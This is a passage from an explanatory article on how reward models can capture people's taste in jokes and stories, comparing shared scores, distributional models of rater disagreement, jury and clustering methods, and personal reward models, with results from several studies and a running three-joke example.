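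The jokes come from the Reddit forum r/Jokes. Among jokes of similar length, format and topic, the researchers labeled the top quarter by votes as winners and the bottom quarter as losers. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, another Reddit forum, where users write fiction in response to a prompt. The table shows how often each model ranked a random winner above a random loser.

| Model | Jokes | Stories |
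|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 63.4% | 60.9% |
| Programs and written criteria | 72.1% | 66.5% |
| Full model | 76.0% | 79.2% |

These results support the shared view because a model can learn a good part of a crowd's taste from the text alone, and for jokes, most of what it learns can be put into words. The written criteria for jokes gain 22.1 points over chance, which is 85% of the full model's 26 points. The researchers had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to describe, so this result surprised them. Two of the strongest criteria were how shareable a joke is and how well it misdirects the reader.

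For stories, the written criteria achieve only 57% of the full model's gain. When the two models ranked AI-written stories, the criteria-based model favored rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Readers seem to agree more with the full model. When the two models chose different human-written stories for the same prompt, the full model's choice was the readers' favorite about 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based model's.

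But the study does not show how much of people's taste in jokes is shared. Each joke has only a vote total, so a joke that half the readers loved can have the same total as one that everybody mildly liked. Spangher and colleagues say they cannot separate unstated shared preference from differences between raters without data on individual raters, which they have only for academic peer review. For the same reason, the fourth part of their formula combines lasting personal taste with noise.

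The joke task is also easier than choosing between jokes in general, because it leaves out the middle half of the vote range, where the crowd's verdict was least clear. The researchers also dropped jokes under 200 characters, which removed 87% of the collection and presumably most of the one-liners.

The models did worse on a harder task. Every year a guest editor picks the 50 best very short stories from a longlist compiled by the magazine *Wigleaf*. The models ranked a chosen story above a rejected one only about 60% of the time. Perhaps each guest editor has a private taste that a shared score can't capture, or perhaps the stories differed little in quality, since everything on the longlist had already impressed somebody.

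### The New Yorker caption contest

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. Other readers rate these online as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", and the average ratings produce a ranking. Researchers have used these rankings for years to train and test models of humor.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, gave models a description of a cartoon and two captions, one from the crowd's top ten and one ranked around 1,000th, and asked which the crowd preferred. The best earlier accuracy was about 67%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons, with another model's explanations of the jokes, raised its accuracy to 82.4% on new cartoons.

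That score is out of date because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, but the comparison behind it is still useful. The researchers also told models to imagine being a typical reader, such as a lawyer in her fifties who grew up with the magazine. The best of these instructions gained only three points, so the model needed examples of the crowd's choices to learn its taste.

Zhou and colleagues then tested five human experts, including Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. The experts saw the actual cartoons and chose the funnier caption in 100 pairs. Half of the pairs matched the crowd's top-ranked caption against the one ranked 1,000th, and the other half matched the 30th against the 300th.

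| | Rank 1 or 1,000 | Rank 30 or 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert's match with the crowd | 78% | 62% |
| Majority of the five experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85% | 68% |
| Agreement between two experts | 77% | 68% |

Mankoff did best, but the majority vote did better than the average expert. Averaging even five opinions gets closer to the crowd's opinion than one typical opinion does.

The second column gives weaker support for a shared score. When the captions were closer in rank, two experts agreed only 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The crowd's ranking also counts as the right answer, so an expert who prefers the caption at rank 300 gets a lower score. Since the experts judged each pair only once, the study can't show whether they would stick to their minority choices.

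The magazine's editors also judge the contest's captions, choosing three finalists for each cartoon. Spangher and colleagues compared these finalists with the crowd's 20 highest-rated captions for the same cartoon that the editors had passed over. A simple model based on word frequencies told the two groups apart only about 55% of the time. The researchers left the contest out of their comparisons between fields because their models had no access to the cartoons. Still, the contest shows that a developer who wants one shared score has to decide whose judgments it should reflect, since a model trained on the crowd's ratings would favor many captions that the editors turned down.

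### Leaderboards for funny models

A shared scale can rank joke writers as well as jokes. In *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), nine language models wrote jokes for the same 700 prompts. An AI judge compared the jokes in pairs, naming the winner's comic techniques and the loser's faults. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the results gave each language model a single rating.

One of the nine was HumorGen-7B, a small model that Ajayi and Mitra trained specifically for humor, and it performed about as well as far larger systems. The others included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken those two, so the ranking matters less now than the method.

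To check the ranking, the researchers had a second AI judge from a different company decide the same contests. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.889. Nine models form 36 pairs, so the judges ordered 34 pairs the same way and two in opposite ways.

This stability is impressive, but it again comes partly from averaging. Each model's rating summarizes hundreds of jokes, so two judges could disagree about many single jokes and still agree on which model is funnier overall. The judges also followed the same detailed instructions, based on a theory of verbal humor, and may share tendencies because of similar training data. The main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the models being rated. Ajayi and Mitra knew that AI judges can favor jokes from their own model family, and they rejected judging methods that showed this bias.

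They also compared the AI judge with people on difficult pairs in which both jokes were funny. The judge's agreement with people tracked people's agreement with one another. This is a fair test of whether an AI can stand in for a human judge, but if people often disagree about such pairs, an AI can pass it and still often disagree with any particular reader.

### Cost, inspection and privacy

The practical arguments for a shared score are stronger than the claim that it captures most of people's taste. Zhou and colleagues needed only a few thousand pairs to train a model on the taste of a magazine's readers, while a separate model for each reader would need enough choices from that reader. The shared data was cheap, though, mainly because readers had already voted for free.

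Having one score also makes mistakes easier to find. When Spangher and colleagues first tried to separate the editors' finalists from other captions, a test model scored 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model was relying on quotation marks, which were curly on the magazine's website and straight or absent in the other captions, and had learned nothing about humor. The researchers found the problem by examining one model on one dataset. A similar fault that affected only some of a million personal models would be harder to spot.

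An auditor can check whether a shared score predicts the crowd's average, but needs the individual answers to see that a large minority dislikes the top-ranked joke. As the three-joke example showed, a score trained on pairwise choices may not even follow average enjoyment.

A shared score has a privacy advantage when people use the system. The advantage is smaller when developers collect the data, because raters can stay anonymous whether the scores are shared or individual.

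Finally, a shared score reflects only the people whose ratings it is based on, but different groups often agree. Brielmann and Pelli found that men's and women's average ratings of the OASIS photographs correlated at 0.94, so a score based on one sex's ratings would rank most pictures much as the other sex does. The clearest exception was a set of 14 photographs of nude couples. Women rated 12 of them more than a point higher than men did, so a model trained mostly on men's ratings would give those pictures lower scores for everyone.

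## The case for modeling the spread of raters

In the three-joke example, the mild joke has a mean rating of 6 and the pun 5.85. Everybody finds the mild joke fairly funny, while people either love the pun or dislike it. A shared reward model trained on those ratings would still give the two jokes nearly equal scores. A distributional reward model captures the disagreement over the pun because it predicts how each joke's scores are spread across raters.

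Supporters of this approach see disagreement as information that averaging discards, because a rater who dislikes a popular joke has not necessarily made an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in interpretation and values. A system can also use this information without profiling anyone, since developers can learn the spread from anonymous answers and the finished reward model needs no data about the person who asks for a joke.

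### Learning a spread from choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions of a method they call distributional preference learning. Both use the same anonymous choices as a shared reward model but produce a range of scores for each item.

The mean-and-variance version gives each item a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a bell curve. To predict whether item A beats item B, the method treats the comparison as one random draw from each curve, with the higher draw winning:

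P(A wins) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training reduces −log P(the recorded winner wins), as it does for a shared reward model.

Suppose item A's mean rating is one point higher than item B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins about 92% of the time. If both are 2, A wins only 64% of the time. A close vote can therefore result from similar means or from wide spreads. To tell these apart, the model needs each item's results against many others, because an item with a wide spread sometimes loses to weak items and sometimes beats strong ones.

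The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and gives each item a probability for every score on the list. It can represent two camps of raters, such as a 55% chance of a 9 and a 45% chance of a 2 for the pun. A bell curve for the pun would peak at 5.85, although nobody gave it a rating close to that. To find the probability that A beats B, the method sums the probabilities of all score pairs in which A's score is higher, then adds half the probability of a tie. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice.

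The spread includes every hidden influence on raters' choices, including carelessness, so a wide spread can mean that raters have different tastes or that they answer inconsistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not intend it to represent the model's uncertainty about an item it has seen too rarely, since unlimited data would remove that uncertainty but not the spread.

### Measuring hidden differences

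The method also yields a summary figure for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the item means / (variance of the item means + average variance within an item)

An r² of 1 would mean that the items account for all the variation in scores. A lower r² means that more of the variation comes from something outside the reward model's input. For the three jokes, r² is only about 0.02, because their mean scores are close together and two of them divide people sharply.

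Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset. Raters followed an instruction to choose the more helpful answer in about half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained models on each half and then on both together, without labeling which instruction the raters had followed.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
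|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the hidden difference in the combined data. But they give very different r² values for the same data, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one version, and its absolute value is not very informative.

The test also relied on a hidden difference between two written instructions that often call for opposite answers, not on a difference in taste. A division between people who like puns and people who like nonsense may be much harder to detect, because tastes overlap more than those instructions do.

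### What a developer can do with a spread

The most cautious way to use the spread is to avoid divisive items. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this with jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They paired a safe answer to each request with a harmful one and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. A standard reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The categorical version did so 32.1% of the time when they scored each answer by the mean of its distribution, but only 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile instead.

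The harmful answers were helpful but also dangerous, so their scores were widely spread and the lowest were very low. The change did not affect the categorical model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary requests, which stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

A joke for a company newsletter should probably offend or bore as few people as possible, but a comedy app whose users can skip a joke might do better with jokes that some of them love. A simple way to adjust a joke's score is to subtract part of the standard deviation for the newsletter or add it for the app. The table shows the adjusted scores for the three jokes, using 0.4 standard deviations.

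| Joke | Mean | Avoiding division | Seeking division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild joke | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Pun | 5.85 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Nonsense joke | 5.15 | 3.8 | 6.5 |

A developer could also offer several drafts. If the system shows both the pun and the nonsense joke, everybody gets a joke they rate 9. But judged by mean and spread alone, a second pun would look like the better second draft, because it would have the same spread as the first and a higher mean than the nonsense joke. Nonsense fans would then get two jokes they rate 2. Choosing drafts that complement each other requires data on whether the people who dislike one draft like the other.

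Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the avoidance of divisive items. They also suggest that developers read the items with the widest spreads to find out what divides people.

### What the spread leaves out

A distributional reward model can show that people disagree about the pun, but not whether the next user will like it. Its formula also treats the scores of two items as independent draws, although people's tastes are correlated across items.

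If the categorical version has learned the true spreads of the pun and the nonsense joke, independent draws would give both jokes a 9 about a quarter of the time and both a 2 just as often. But nobody in the example loves both jokes or dislikes both. The formula still predicts the right win rate for the pun, 55%, because it splits the ties equally.

Both the true spreads and some false ones fit all three comparisons exactly. If nine people in ten rated the nonsense joke 6 and the rest rated it 5, the mild joke and the pun would each still beat it 55% of the time after splitting ties. The three win rates therefore cannot show whether the nonsense joke divides people. The mean-and-variance version fits the win rates best when it assigns nearly all the spread to either the pun or the nonsense joke, and both choices fit equally well.

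More varied comparisons can help a reward model learn spreads. A nonsense joke with ratings of 5 and 6 would always beat the dull joke that everybody rates 4, while the real one loses to it 55% of the time. Developers should therefore include weak and strong items in the comparisons, not just a few good candidates.

Another remedy is to collect some ratings alongside choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels because choices alone do not determine a model's means and variances. According to the paper, Frick raised this problem in 2025 and found that a model with both means and variances performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

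*Judging with Confidence* (2025) avoids the independence assumption by predicting the result for each pair directly. When several people have judged a pair, the method trains an AI judge to predict the share who preferred one answer. For the pun and the nonsense joke, the target would be 55%. This makes the prediction simpler, but the share describes the pair as a whole, so it does not show which joke is divisive. It also cannot distinguish a lasting split in taste from indifferent people choosing at random.

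### Newer distributional models

Early distributional models used bell curves, which have a single peak and so cannot represent two opposing camps of raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with a technique from image generation. The model starts with random noise and turns it, step by step, into a score for a particular answer. Repeating the process 32 times with different noise produces 32 scores, whose distribution can take any shape.

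One analysis measured how often opinions form camps in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated the same chatbot answers from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the ratings of 28% of answers fell into separate clusters, and 24% of answers had both low and high ratings. Some of these patterns may be due to chance, because gaps easily appear among a handful of ratings.

The model's predicted spreads were closer to the human ones than a baseline that gave every answer the same spread. On one measure of distance, where lower is better, it scored 0.80 for helpfulness against the baseline's 1.03. The results for correctness were mixed, with the baseline ahead on two of three measures. The model also found separate clusters more often when raters disagreed:

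| Human ratings of helpfulness | Answers for which the model predicted separate clusters |
|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The trend is in the right direction, but the model predicted separate clusters for more than a third of the answers on which people nearly agreed (first row). A developer who used it to look for divisive answers would get many false alarms.

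Wang and colleagues also tried to avoid divisive answers by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean score. This improved the choice of answers in every test, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Skipping the most uncertain comparisons helped more. When the model skipped 30% of the pairs of answers, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness. A joke-writing assistant could use a similar rule to decide when to ask users what they like.

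These tests concerned helpfulness, harmlessness and correctness. Penalizing disagreement makes sense especially for correctness, where it often means that some raters are wrong. The same penalty applied to jokes would remove many that people love.

A reward model can output a distribution over scores without modeling how raters differ. *Z-Reward* (2026) predicts a probability for each possible score of an image, but the paper describes these probabilities as the model's uncertainty over neighboring scores, not an observed spread of human ratings. Such a model could put nearly all its probability on a score of 3 when half of the raters gave the image a 1 and half gave it a 5.

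When the data consists of ratings, some of the predicted spread will come from raters using the scale differently, which doesn't affect which joke a person prefers. *PEBS* (2026) addresses this by estimating how each rater uses the scale.

### Can a model spot a divisive joke?

HaHackathon, a competition described in *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), tested this directly on humor. Its 10,000 short texts came mostly from Twitter. Twenty Americans judged each text, five from each of four age groups. Those who recognized a text as a joke rated it from 1 to 5 or marked that they did not get it, which counted as 0.

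The raters agreed well about what was a joke (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74) but very little about what was funny (0.12). An alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, Krippendorff's does not rise just because there are more raters.

Meaney and colleagues called a joke controversial if its ratings had a variance above the median for all the jokes, 1.79. Thirty-six teams built systems to predict this label from the text. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged jokes that are controversial with the share of controversial jokes that the system flags. The winning team scored 0.630, and a simple baseline built on the language model BERT scored 0.623.

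Five teams had the same F1 score of 0.6242 and the same accuracy of 45.37%, which a program would get by labeling every joke controversial. The winner did only slightly better, and its accuracy of 49.4% was lower than the 54.6% it would have had by labeling no joke controversial.

The average rating helped predict which jokes were controversial. Meaney and colleagues calculated that someone who knew each joke's true average and called every joke above 2 controversial would be right 58% of the time. This is partly arithmetic, since ratings can't vary much when nearly everyone rates a joke 1.

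The competition is only weak evidence against distributional reward models. Language models have improved a lot since 2021, and the labels were unreliable. Each joke had only 20 raters, and another group of 20 could easily shift the variance by half a point, which would change the label of many jokes near the median. In a fairer test, a current model would predict the whole spread, and each joke would have more raters. The low agreement would still be a problem, because some of the variance presumably comes from raters who would change their own answers on another day.

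### Predicting each rater

A system can predict each rater's response and then combine the predictions, instead of predicting the spread directly. This preserves the links between a rater's tastes, which drawing each rating independently would lose. For example, the system can predict that the same rater will love the pun and dislike the nonsense joke.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) used a single model to predict each annotator's labels for text, including labels for hate speech. A majority vote over these predictions gave the final label. The model matched or beat the baseline models on seven subjective tasks. The variation among its predictions also tracked annotators' actual disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did.

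The method also addresses inconsistency in the data. When different people judge two similar sentences, the majority vote may label one hate speech and the other acceptable. If the model predicts every annotator's label for both sentences, the result depends less on who happened to see which one.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose whose predicted opinions count. The method has four steps:

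1. The developer sets the composition of a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for raters over 55.
2. The system draws raters from the dataset who fit those seats.
3. It predicts each juror's decision and averages the decisions.
4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the juries' averages.

An ordinary reward model also gives some groups more influence than others, depending on who supplied the data. A jury makes that weighting visible and lets the developer change it without collecting new ratings.

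*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses personal reward models as jurors, each built from a small set of shared components. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To keep up with changing values, developers periodically recruit new people and fit new jurors from a small number of comparisons.

The choice of voting rule matters when candidates are similar. Suppose a language model writes two nearly identical puns and a nonsense joke. If 30% of jurors rank the first pun highest, 25% the second and 45% the nonsense joke, counting only first choices picks the nonsense joke. Freedman's main rule is instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to the jurors' next choices. Here the second pun's votes go to the first, which wins with 55%. This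 is useful because language models often produce clusters of similar answers.

Freedman tested the system on moral questions with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and compared instant-runoff voting with three other rules, including Borda count. When all the jurors came from one century, all four rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so in only one of three. This suggests that the voting rule matters most when the jurors are most divided. However, Freedman specified the jurors' values by hand, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it would represent real people's values, let alone their taste.

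A jury also picks one answer for everyone. In the three-joke example, 55% of jurors would vote for the pun, and nonsense fans would be no better off than with a shared reward model. *Hidden Consensus* raises the same objection to methods that account for diversity but then settle on a single target. Predictions for individual jurors are more useful for choosing a set of drafts. A system could use them to find that everyone likes either the pun or the nonsense joke, which it could not learn from each joke's spread of ratings alone.

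These methods need labels showing which answers came from the same rater, so they require more data about raters than distributional preference learning does. They need no information about the people who use the finished system.

### Sorting raters into groups

Predicting each rater's answers separately works poorly if most raters have answered only a few questions. Developers can instead sort raters into groups with similar tastes and pool the data within each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed. The resulting models predicted subjective labels better than both majority-vote models and models of individual annotators, and they took less compute to train because there were fewer groups than people.

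The most detailed study of this kind for humor is *Who Laughs with Whom* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2026). It covers Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players write witty responses to a prompt. The data come from a website where people can cast up to three votes per prompt, and each vote carries a user ID. The researchers kept the 276 users who had cast at least 100 votes. These users cast 57,751 votes on 14,389 responses.

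To compare users, Murakami and colleagues listed how often each user had voted for each response. They gave less weight to responses that many people had chosen, because those votes are weak evidence of a user's particular taste. They then compressed each list to 100 numbers and used a standard algorithm to sort the users into seven groups.

Next they looked at what each group found funny. They described every response by 45 features of its language, such as length and use of slang, and 11 types of humor, such as parody or self-deprecation. GPT-5.1 assigned the types of humor, and human checkers judged 85.5% of its labels correct.

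The researchers estimated the weight of each feature with a Bradley-Terry model that compared features instead of responses. If a group gave more votes to a response with wordplay and dialogue than to one with slang, wordplay and dialogue would each get a win over slang. Features found in both responses would not count. Repeating this over all pairs of responses to the same prompt gave every feature a score within each group.

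| Group | Among its most liked features | Among its least liked features |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Dialogue (+0.49) | Self-deprecation (−0.61) |
| C1 | Self-deprecation (+0.61) | Names repeated from the prompt (−0.27) |
| C4 | Ending with an ellipsis (+0.44) | Internet slang (−0.60) |
| C5 | Internet slang (+0.65) | Nonsense (−0.23) |
| C6 | Nonsense (+0.28) | Ending with an ellipsis (−0.83) |

C0 and C1 have opposite scores for self-deprecation. C1 would prefer it to a feature with a score of 0 about 65% of the time, and C0 about 35%. Averaged over the two groups, the effect would nearly vanish, and a shared reward model might learn that self-deprecation makes no difference. Most groups liked wordplay, though, and many disliked very long responses.

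A response can contain many features, so these scores do not isolate what makes people laugh. If self-deprecating jokes also tend to be short, for example, some of their score may come from people liking short jokes.

### Which group do language models resemble?

Murakami and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick the funniest response to each prompt, and estimated the weights behind their choices. The weights of GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated with those of C0 at 0.57 and 0.52. All three models' weights correlated negatively with those of users as a whole, at between −0.22 and −0.36. Comparing the models only with the average user would have suggested that they had an unusual sense of humor, but in some respects they resembled one group of people.

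Persona prompts changed the models' choices. When the researchers told Gemini to answer as a 45-year-old woman, its correlation with C0 rose from 0.39 to 0.63. When they told it to answer as a 20-year-old man, its correlation with C3 rose from 0.10 to 0.34. The effects were weaker for GPT-5.1 and Claude. These results do not show that C0 consists of middle-aged women, because the website has no verified information about its users. The correlations are also between feature weights, so a model's weights could be similar to a group's even if it chose different jokes.

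### Types of people or a continuum?

The seven groups overlap heavily. To measure how well groups separate, researchers use the silhouette score, which for each person is

(b − a) / the larger of a and b

where a is the average distance to the other members of the person's own group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and 0 means that people are as close to another group as to their own. The average here was 0.025, so a typical user was only about 2.5% closer to their own group than to the next one.

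This suggests that senses of humor form a continuum, which the algorithm split into groups. It would have returned seven groups in any case, because it always produces as many as the researcher requests. But the evidence for a continuum isn't conclusive. Two people with identical tastes may rarely vote for the same response when there are thousands to choose from, and such sparse data can blur real groups.

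The different weights are weaker evidence for distinct groups than they appear, because Murakami and colleagues used the same votes to form the groups and to estimate their weights. The groups' weights would differ somewhat even if users' votes differed only by chance. A stronger test would form the groups from half of each user's votes and check whether the same weights appeared in the other half. The researchers also caution that the groups may partly reflect which prompts people chose to vote on.

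Groups can still be useful when tastes vary continuously. Clothing comes in small, medium and large even though body sizes vary continuously, and a few versions of a joke writer could suit more people than one version does. People near the border between two groups would gain least, and with a silhouette score of 0.025 there must be many of them.

### Do age, gender and politics predict humor?

Facts that people can report in a short survey seem to be poor guides to their taste in humor, although grouping people by such facts would be simpler and Gordon and colleagues' juries can work this way. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) returned to the HaHackathon ratings and compared men with women. It paired men's average ratings of jokes with women's, and the men's rating was higher in 53.3% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap was larger for personal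 offense, for which men gave the higher rating in only 41.5% of pairs.

These figures compare how highly men and women rate jokes overall, which is mostly a rater effect. Men and women could have the same average and still like different jokes. The ratings of offensive jokes showed some sign of this. Women gave lower humor ratings to jokes they thought generally offensive, while men's humor and offensiveness ratings were almost unrelated.

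In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) looked at more kinds of group. They used records from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with a rude or absurd card. In each of 4,947 rounds, a player had picked the funniest of ten cards. Five language models chose from the same ten cards twice, shown in a different order each time.

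The models matched the player's choice in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. Picking the card that won most often in other games, regardless of the sentence, matched the player's choice in 19.1% of rounds. The models agreed with one another much more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds, partly because they tended to pick cards in certain positions in the list and cards about certain subjects, especially bodily humor.

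A model with a low average match could still share one group's sense of humor and misjudge everyone else's. Fettach and colleagues therefore compared the results by gender, sexual orientation, race, political ideology, country and US state. They found no substantial differences, but the test could have missed them because only 824 players could be identified, with about three rounds each. The test also measured how well the models matched each group, not how far the groups differed from one another, so two groups could choose completely different cards and still match a model equally often.

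Fettach and colleagues suggest studying groups defined by style of humor next. A developer can find such groups from people's choices, as Murakami and colleagues did, without asking about age or politics. But the developer can't place a new person in a group without first collecting enough of that person's choices.

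## The case for a reward model of each person

A developer who has collected enough of someone's choices to assign that person to a group can also use the choices to train a personal reward model. People with unusual tastes then don't have to settle for a model of the nearest group's tastes.

Gârbacea argues that a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist, and that the harm adds up for someone in the minority on length, formality and tone at once. If three such preferences each split people 60–40 and are independent, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three.

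Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem does not strictly apply to reward models, which produce continuous scores instead of rankings. Gârbacea uses it only to argue more broadly that every way of merging preferences involves a value judgment.

According to Gârbacea, personalization would help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. In the three-joke example, that requires a personal reward model that makes no mistakes, because a pun fan who gets the nonsense joke rates it 2. If the model picks the right one of these two jokes with probability p, the average rating is

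9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p

This is higher than 6, the rating everyone gives the mild joke, only if p is above 4/7 (about 57%). Personalization that is only slightly better than guessing is therefore worse than giving everyone the mild joke.

### Objections and replies

One of the six objections Gârbacea answers is that shared models already serve hundreds of millions of people well enough. Gârbacea replies that these people have no personal version to compare with, and that a high average can hide dissatisfied minorities. Both are good reasons to distrust satisfaction figures, but only a direct comparison could show that people prefer the personal version.

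Critics also say that developers should improve reasoning and accuracy before personalizing anything. Gârbacea sees no conflict between the two, because personalization adds little overhead to a capable model, and an explanation at the wrong level doesn't help the reader even if it is accurate.

The claim about cost depends on methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the large model unchanged. Gârbacea cites a system that can serve thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor. Memory limits and new users with no history remain problems, but Gârbacea expects engineers to solve them.

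If everyone has a different model, the models are harder to audit and it is harder to hold anyone accountable for them. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", which lets style, tone and length vary but keeps factual accuracy and safety rules the same for everyone. Sensitive and value-laden topics fall in between and require extra safeguards. Jokes are hard to place in this scheme, because a preference for puns is a matter of style, but a joke that demeans a group can affect people other than the one who asked for it.

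Another worry is that a system that knows what appeals to someone can use that knowledge to manipulate them. Gârbacea replies that pushing everyone toward the majority's preferences is also a form of manipulation. The comparison is strained, because a shared model can't target one person's weaknesses. Gârbacea more convincingly proposes letting people see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them.

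The most important objection for taste is that preferences may be too unstable to learn. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that instability is a reason to model preferences better. Better modeling can help when preferences change in a regular way, as when someone wants short answers at work and long ones at home, but it can't help with random error. Gârbacea gives no figures for how much of people's taste is stable.

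### A separate model for each person

The most direct method is to train a separate reward model on each person's ratings. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with research ideas, which are partly a matter of taste because two competent researchers may want to pursue different ones.

Gu and colleagues collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models write one idea for each. Two PhD students each rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, which would take more than 33 hours per student at a minute per idea. Three language models also rated the ideas, and the paper calls all five raters "researchers". For each rater, Gu and colleagues used LoRA to train a reward model based on Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters.

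The reward model scores all the ideas for a request, and training compares these scores with the person's ratings. To do this, it turns both sets of numbers into shares:

share of an idea = exp(its score / 0.5) / sum of exp(score / 0.5) over all ideas for the request

If a request had three ideas rated 2, 1 and 0, their target shares would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. The further the model's shares are from the targets, the larger the loss. A second term with a small weight pulls the predicted scores toward the ratings themselves.

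Gu and colleagues tested each reward model on 80 requests they had not used to fit it. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two ideas a student had rated higher.

| Source of the training ratings | Student 1's choices | Student 2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same student | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| Other student | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| Best of the three language models | 67.1% | 62.0% |

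The personal reward models did best, but a model trained on the other student's ratings was only 1.9 points behind for one student and 5.4 points behind for the other. The models therefore mostly learned taste that the students shared, perhaps partly because the students worked in the same lab. The true gap may be even smaller, because Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to decide which saved version of each model to keep, which gives the personal models an advantage.

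For each student, they then trained a small language model to write ideas that the student's reward model would score highly. Student 1 preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and student 2 in 17 of 30. Someone choosing at random would reach 19 or more about one time in ten. The students didn't compare their own model's ideas with those from the other student's model, so their results don't show that personalization made the difference. The three language models made that comparison and preferred ideas from their own model in 63% to 97% of pairs.

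A further test removed parts of the training. Normally, a quality judge that is the same for everyone subtracts points for problems such as invented findings or an infeasible plan. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models, preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 pairs when the other version lacked the quality judge, and in 51 of 76 when it lacked the personal reward model. For this rater, at least, the quality judge mattered more than the personal reward model.

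### Shared functions with personal weights

Training a separate model for each person makes little use of what people have in common. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead treat each person's taste as a mixture of a few shared reward functions:

person's score = w₁ × R₁(item) + w₂ × R₂(item) + … + w_B × R_B(item)

The functions R are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Recommender systems have long used similar methods to predict what people will like based on a few of their past ratings.

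Training uses choices labeled by person. It puts each person's scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the functions and everyone's weights together until the formula predicts the choices as well as possible. For a new person, the system keeps the functions fixed and fits only that person's weights.

Suppose training on pun fans and nonsense fans has produced two functions:

| Joke | Pun function | Nonsense function |
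|---|---|---|
| Pun | 9 | 2 |
| Nonsense joke | 2 | 9 |
| Mild joke | 6 | 6 |

A new person, Cara, hasn't rated anything yet. A sensible starting weight for her on the pun function is 0.55, because 55% of the earlier raters were pun fans. Her predicted scores then equal the average ratings.

Cara then rates the pun 8. If w is her weight on the pun function,

9w + 2(1 − w) = 8, so w = 6/7

From one rating, the system predicts that she would give the nonsense joke, which she has never seen, a score of 2 × 6/7 + 9 × 1/7 = 3.

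That prediction also depends on a single rating. Suppose 8 is Cara's lasting opinion of the pun, but a bad mood lowers her rating.

| Cara's rating of the pun | Weight on the pun function | Predicted score for the nonsense joke |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6/7 | 3 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 4 |
| 5 | 3/7 | 6 |

Each point of error in her rating of the pun moves the prediction for the nonsense joke by one point in the opposite direction. If she rated the pun 5, the system would predict that she likes the nonsense joke better. More ratings reduce the problem. If she rates the pun 7 and later rates the nonsense joke 3, the best compromise is a weight of 11/14, which halves the error. Asking her to rate the mild joke would not help, because both functions give it a 6, so any weights would fit her answer equally well.

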